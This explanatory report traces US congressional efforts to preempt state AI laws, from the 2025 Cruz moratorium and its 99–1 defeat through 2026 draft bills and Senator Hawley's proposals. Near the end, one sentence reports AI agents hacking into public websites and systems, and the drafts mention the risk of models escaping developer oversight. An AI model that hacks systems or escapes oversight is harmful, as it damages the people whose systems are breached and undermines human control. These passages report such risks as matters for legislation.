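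Some of the criticism went too far. The coalition and Cantwell both said the deal would require states to prove that their laws were not too burdensome, but the amendment did not say who had to prove it. The coalition also warned of danger to laws in all fifty states, but also predicted that many states would turn down the money and keep their laws. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell claimed that the deal would block old laws against robocalls, such as one Arkansas passed in 1981, but a machine that only dials numbers and plays a recording hardly fits the amendment's definitions of AI.

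The central objection, which did not depend on any of these claims, was Arnold and Bullock's point that the test could also apply to laws the earlier draft had exempted, such as rules on facial recognition and data protection. The compromise was shorter than the provision it replaced but harsher in this respect.

### Blackburn withdraws

Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday evening, about a day after announcing it. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law before it blocked states from regulating AI.

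According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the letter from the 130 organizations seems to have prompted Blackburn's reversal, and she abandoned the deal when Cruz refused to remove the burden test. She was also under pressure from the right, where Bannon and Davis had spent the day attacking the deal and telling listeners that lobbyists had put a "semi-truck sized" loophole in it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. On the Senate floor, Blackburn mentioned governors, state legislators, attorneys general and members of the House who had concerns about the language. It is hard to say which of these groups influenced her most.

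Hawley does not seem to have commented publicly on the deal during the day or so it lasted. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* reported that it was unclear whether the deal would satisfy him. News From The States still expected him, Johnson and Jerry Moran of Kansas to vote against the moratorium.

After the deal collapsed, the ten-year version of the moratorium was still in the bill. Cantwell and Markey had already filed an amendment to strike it, and Blackburn now supported doing so. Cruz told a reporter that "the night is young". According to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a blog post that collected reactions from that night, the reporter counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium, one short of the number needed, and Davis replied that there were more.

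### The vote

Cruz took the floor at 4:04 a.m. on July 1. He said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily. He blamed its failure on "outside interests" and listed China, several Democratic politicians and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten among those who hated it. He did not mention Bannon, Davis or the Republican governors.

Cruz then withdrew the compromise, saying that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". He suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead. She argued that the Senate had shown it could not legislate on emerging technology, while the states had passed such laws.

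Blackburn's amendment, number 2814, consisted of the words "Strike section 40012." Voting began at 4:09 a.m., and at 4:24 the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1. Hawley and Cruz both voted for it, and only Tillis voted against.

Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) listed Cantwell, Markey and Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, as Blackburn's partners on the amendment. The Congressional Record shows that Amy Klobuchar, Lisa Murkowski and Andy Kim joined as cosponsors. Hawley did not cosponsor it, and the Senate never voted on the amendment he had planned in June.

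The Senate passed the whole bill at 12:02 p.m., with Vice President JD Vance breaking a 50–50 tie. Hawley voted yes, and three Republicans (Collins, Paul and Tillis) voted no. Any Republican who voted yes could have defeated the bill by switching, so Hawley could have demanded the moratorium's removal in exchange for his vote. Greene made that threat in the House, but Hawley does not seem to have done so publicly.

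### Whether 99 senators opposed preemption

In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, the Center for American Progress later blamed the moratorium's defeat on its drafting and the contortions needed to fit it into a reconciliation bill, rather than on near-unanimous Senate opposition to a ban on state AI laws. This account is more credible because the think tank opposed the moratorium and had good reason to present the vote as a rejection of the whole idea.

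The 99–1 vote was a poor measure of senators' opinions on the moratorium. Cruz voted to strike his own provision, as did Rounds and Lummis, who had defended the policy. The moratorium had lost by the time the roll call began, so a vote to keep it would have angered governors and populist activists without saving it. A vote on the compromise, which Cruz withdrew, would have measured opinion much better.

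Before that night, at least six Republicans had come out against the moratorium or looked likely to vote against it: Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Johnson, Moran and Collins. Adding Murkowski, based on her cosponsorship, and all 47 Democrats gives 54 senators, a modest majority. Many of them objected only to preemption without federal rules. A senior Democratic aide told Axios (*What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy*, 2025) that the whole point was that Congress could not stop the states from acting until it had passed laws of its own.

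Even the single vote against the amendment, cast by Tillis, is hard to interpret. According to the blog post, he was voting against all amendments on principle. That is not quite accurate, since a few hours earlier he had voted with every other Republican to waive the budget rules for an amendment on teachers. He had also criticized state-by-state regulation of AI, so he may have agreed with the moratorium.

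The think tank's explanation of the cause is less convincing. Reconciliation did hurt Cruz, because it led him to tie the moratorium to broadband grants, which alarmed states that might otherwise have paid little attention. But Hawley, Blackburn and Greene all opposed the moratorium before he did so. The governors wrote on the day MacDonough confined the condition to the new money, and they still objected to losing their powers. The Byrd rule did not require the burden test, either. Cruz lost Blackburn's support by keeping it, which suggests a real disagreement about which state laws should survive. Reconciliation also helped him, since an ordinary bill would have needed 60 votes.

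### Hawley's share of the result

Blackburn did more than Hawley to defeat the moratorium. She led the letter to Thune, worked openly with Cantwell and offered the amendment that passed. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) called her the loudest Republican against it. Cruz had thought he could win the vote, but her reversal turned it into a rout.

If Blackburn had stood by the deal, and only Hawley, Paul and Johnson had broken with their party, the compromise could have reached 50 votes. Vance would then have broken the tie. He had said earlier in June that he could "go both ways", since he disliked California's regulations but wanted to protect Nashville's artists. The vote would have been close, but a no from Collins or Moran could still have defeated the compromise.

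Hawley was more consistent, opposing the moratorium from May until the vote, and there is no sign that he ever considered a shorter version. By planning an amendment, he showed Cruz early on that clearing the Byrd rule would not end the fight. He also helped make opposition respectable among populist Republicans, although Bannon and Davis probably reached more of them.

Hawley was easier to replace than Blackburn. Cantwell and Markey were also preparing amendments by June 24, so the Senate would almost certainly have voted on removing the moratorium without him. His vote could have been decisive in a close count, but it no longer was after Blackburn left the deal and Republican support collapsed.

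## Later attempts to override state AI laws, and the rules Hawley wants

### Cruz's framework and the defense bill

Cruz tried again ten weeks after the Senate struck the moratorium. On September 10, 2025, he published a framework for federal AI legislation, and one of its five aims was to prevent a patchwork of burdensome state rules. The bill he introduced with it, the SANDBOX Act, would have let AI companies apply to the White House for two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total. Preemption of state laws was only a goal in the framework, and Congress did not enact it.

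Hawley had attacked the moratorium at the National Conservatism Conference six days earlier. By the end of September he had put his name to two bills that would place new federal duties on AI companies.

In November, House Republicans were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defense bill to which members often attach unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. The Byrd rule does not apply to the NDAA, so Republicans could have written a direct ban on state enforcement without tying it to broadband grants. But the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so even if all 53 Republicans had supported preemption, they would have needed seven Democrats.

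Not all 53 Republican senators supported the new attempt. Fox News reported that Hawley, Blackburn and Johnson, who had united against the original moratorium, were pleased to see this attempt fail. Trump had called for "one Federal Standard" in November, and the White House was pressing Congress to pass one. Thune admitted that putting the moratorium in the defense bill would be difficult and said the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights". By early December, House Republicans had backed away from the plan.

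Hawley called this good news but told Fox News that "vigilance is needed, and Congress needs to act". He said he agreed with people who wanted Congress to create one national standard, and that Congress could start by banning chatbots for minors.

Johnson was much more doubtful. He told Fox News that the country would be better off if Congress passed "a lot fewer laws". He also said he did not know whether to trust the experts, because they had vested interests. He and Hawley could easily vote together against a moratorium but were unlikely to agree on what should come after it.

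### Trump's executive order

Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order against state AI laws, with these main instructions:

- The attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of state AI laws that it considered onerous.
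- The department also had to deny states with such laws their leftover BEAD money, meaning what remained after they had paid for building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The president's advisers had to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws.

Trump told his advisers that their proposal should not override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the proposed legislation, not to the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

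The order's funding condition went further than Cruz had said his provision would. It threatened part of the existing broadband grants and offered no new money that a state could decline.

An executive order cannot invalidate a state law, so the task force had to persuade judges. For its argument about interstate commerce, it faced a difficult precedent. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states. A state law can therefore be constitutional even if it imposes large costs on out-of-state companies. This makes preemption by Congress much more valuable to AI companies than a series of lawsuits.

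Trump's advisers published their legislative recommendations in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, they recommended that Congress preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" on AI. They also said states should not regulate AI development at all, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", or penalize developers when other people use their models unlawfully. States would keep their zoning powers and their general laws against fraud and harm to consumers and children.

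Hawley cautiously welcomed this framework, but it might not have met his demand that state laws on children's safety stay in place "no matter what". The framework protected "generally applicable" child-protection laws, which may not include state laws written specifically for AI chatbots. Its phrase "undue burdens" also resembled the test that had ended the Cruz–Blackburn compromise.

### Blackburn proposes preemption herself

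On March 18, 2026, Blackburn released a discussion draft of her own federal AI bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would override at least some state AI laws. She said the country needed "one federal rulebook for AI" and that fragmented state laws were holding back innovation. In July 2025 she had told the Senate that states should keep their powers because Congress had failed to act.

She had not really changed sides. Roll Call (2026) noted that her earlier criticism was of limits on state regulation without a federal law, and her draft contained nearly 300 pages of federal law. According to Biometric Update, it would have:

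- placed a duty of care on AI developers
- let the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs sue over defective design or a failure to warn
- required safeguards for minors who use chatbots and AI companions
- phased out Section 230, the law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post
- declared that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use
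- created a program in the Energy Department to study the risks of the most advanced AI, including loss of control.

The draft shows how much supporters of preemption disagreed. Trump's advisers thought training AI on copyrighted material was lawful and wanted the courts to decide, while Blackburn wanted Congress to decide against the AI companies. Her office had sent the draft to Cruz, whose support would be important, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026).

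The alliance of July 2025 had agreed only to stop one provision and had no common plan for replacing state laws. Mike Davis, who had spent June 30 attacking Senator Marsha Blackburn's deal with Cruz, endorsed her new draft. He praised it for carrying out Trump's policy of ending "the 50-state patchwork", according to her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. Many Democrats opposed overriding state laws. When the White House published its framework, a group of House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to protect the states' power to regulate AI. One of them, Don Beyer of Virginia, said the White House wanted to kill state laws without setting even minimal federal rules.

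Blackburn's draft has a lot in common with Hawley's proposals, several of which deal with liability, chatbots for children and testing by the Energy Department. Her draft, however, combines such rules with preemption of state laws.

In June 2026 the White House offered Congress a trade close to the one Blackburn had demanded a year earlier. It would accept the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and a federal age-verification requirement in return for preemption of state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The NO FAKES Act would protect people against unauthorized digital copies of their voice or likeness, much as Tennessee's ELVIS Act does. Free speech groups objected to the deal.

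### The House and Senate drafts of 2026

The most detailed bipartisan proposal came from Obernolte, the moratorium's main defender in the House, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts. On June 4 they and four colleagues released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would, for three years, preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but states could still regulate how people and companies use or deploy AI.

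This was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. A state law on hiring algorithms or on chatbots for children would probably have survived, because it regulates how a company uses or offers a model, but a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data would not. Trahan's office also said the bill would "federalize" California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the most advanced models, meaning that their requirements would move into federal law and state attorneys general could still enforce them. Roll Call pointed out that the bill's text made no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it.

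In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plans would also have to cover the risk that a model would escape its developer's oversight. A company that broke the safety requirements could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

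Some safety groups thought the draft conceded too much. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal rules a ceiling on state laws instead of a floor. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control, but said that many states already did more for children and consumers. His complaint is weaker if those laws govern the use of AI, since the draft would have left them in force. Carson's objection is harder to answer because states could not have responded to a new danger in how companies develop models, even if Congress did nothing about it for three years.

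The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". It contrasted the draft with the 2025 moratorium, which it said would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing". Because of that difference, we can't infer from Hawley's fight against the moratorium how he would vote on a bill that paired limited preemption with real federal duties.

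On July 23, Representative Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. It kept the preemption of state laws on AI development for three years. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions". In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI welcomed the independent checks on developers but still objected to the preemption and criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

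In the Senate, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. They had not published a text by mid-September, but Reuters had learned its terms from aides and others close to the talks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

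Cruz's position had changed considerably since 2025, when he tried to pause state laws without any federal safety rules. The senators still disagreed about who should test the models and how much power the government should have. Cantwell, who was not part of the talks, told the Senate that the country needed strong federal standards and independent testing, and she opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) nevertheless called the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year.

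Both efforts stalled before the midterm elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support. Speaker Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress in January.

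### Hawley's own bills

When Roll Call covered the debate in September, Hawley promoted a bill of his own. Together with two other bills, it shows fairly well what federal rules he wants.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, so that people could sue the manufacturer when a defective system injures them. Hawley compared AI to a toy car that breaks and hurts a child, and asked why parents should be able to sue over the toy but not the AI (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)). The bill would give companies a financial reason to make their systems safer and leave much of the detail to courts. Liability works best when a victim can identify the harm and trace it to a product, and is less useful against a catastrophe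 whose damages no company could afford to pay.

Hawley, Blumenthal and other senators proposed the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would prohibit companies from offering minors AI companions, meaning chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional connection or therapy. Companies would have to verify the age of every user, including adults, and their chatbots would have to disclose regularly that they are not human. A company could face criminal penalties if it knowingly offered a chatbot that solicited sexual conduct from minors or encouraged suicide. The bill is narrower than Hawley's "banning chatbots for minors" suggests, since teenagers could still use chatbots that are not companions.

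Hawley's third bill, S. 2938, also with Blumenthal, would require the Energy Department to set up a program to test advanced AI and assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call he was glad the administration was already doing some of this informally, but that he wanted "a little more process around it". A legal requirement would matter because a president can end an informal program at any time.

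In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on S. 2938. They cited recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites and systems, and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly about the dangers of their companies' products. But Speaker Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess.

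All three bills can work without a general ban on state AI laws. Without a preemption clause, a federal law usually overrides a state law only when the two conflict or when Congress has clearly taken over regulation of the whole field. A company can generally obey both a federal rule and a stricter state rule. For example, a state could require safety tests beyond those of the Energy Department, and a developer could pass both. The announcement of the AI LEAD Act also includes no promise of a single national standard.

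The exact wording of these bills would determine how much states could regulate AI, and negotiators could add preemption to any of them to win votes. Hawley would then have to decide how much state power to give up in exchange for federal rules. His demand in March that states keep their child-safety laws suggests one limit.

### A different moratorium

On November 11, 2026, a week after Republicans lost the midterm elections, Hawley called for a moratorium on data centers. *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026) reports that he was the first Republican senator to do so. He put it on a list of things Senate Republicans should do in their last six weeks in the majority, along with suspending the gas tax and funding rural hospitals.

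This proposal has almost nothing in common with the moratorium Hawley fought in 2025, which would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI companies. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) defines a data center moratorium as a temporary legal pause on the construction, approval or expansion of data centers.

Hawley's spokesperson said the pause should last until Congress passed a "bill of rights" guaranteeing taxpayers that their electricity rates would not rise. In February, Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own power source and to disclose how much electricity and other utilities they use. In September, he had proposed ending special tax breaks for data centers that large technology companies build in low-income communities.

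Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, and Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had introduced a bill in March to stop new data centers while Congress worked on AI regulation. Hawley's condition for lifting a pause was much narrower, because a law on electricity rates could satisfy it without regulating AI.

A national pause is also hard to reconcile with Hawley's earlier defense of the states. In March he wanted them to keep control of zoning so that they could refuse data centers. A national pause would prevent states from approving them.

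### The position in December 2026

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress on technology. The patchwork of state AI laws could therefore grow while Congress debates what should replace it.

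Republicans have little time left to pass preemption themselves. A year ago, state AI laws were a major dispute in the defense bill. This year lawmakers are using the bill to push for tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China.

Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats are debating how to set AI rules quickly in the new Congress, and that one senator has proposed a select committee on AI. Cantwell, as the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would normally succeed Cruz as its chair. A weak federal standard with broad preemption would then be much harder to pass.

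Hawley will be in the minority, but his AI bills may have a better chance than they had under Republican control. Democrats will need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Hawley already has Democratic partners. Blumenthal will still be in the Senate, but Durbin is retiring, so Hawley will need a new partner for the AI LEAD Act. Trump could veto any bill that passes, and he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.
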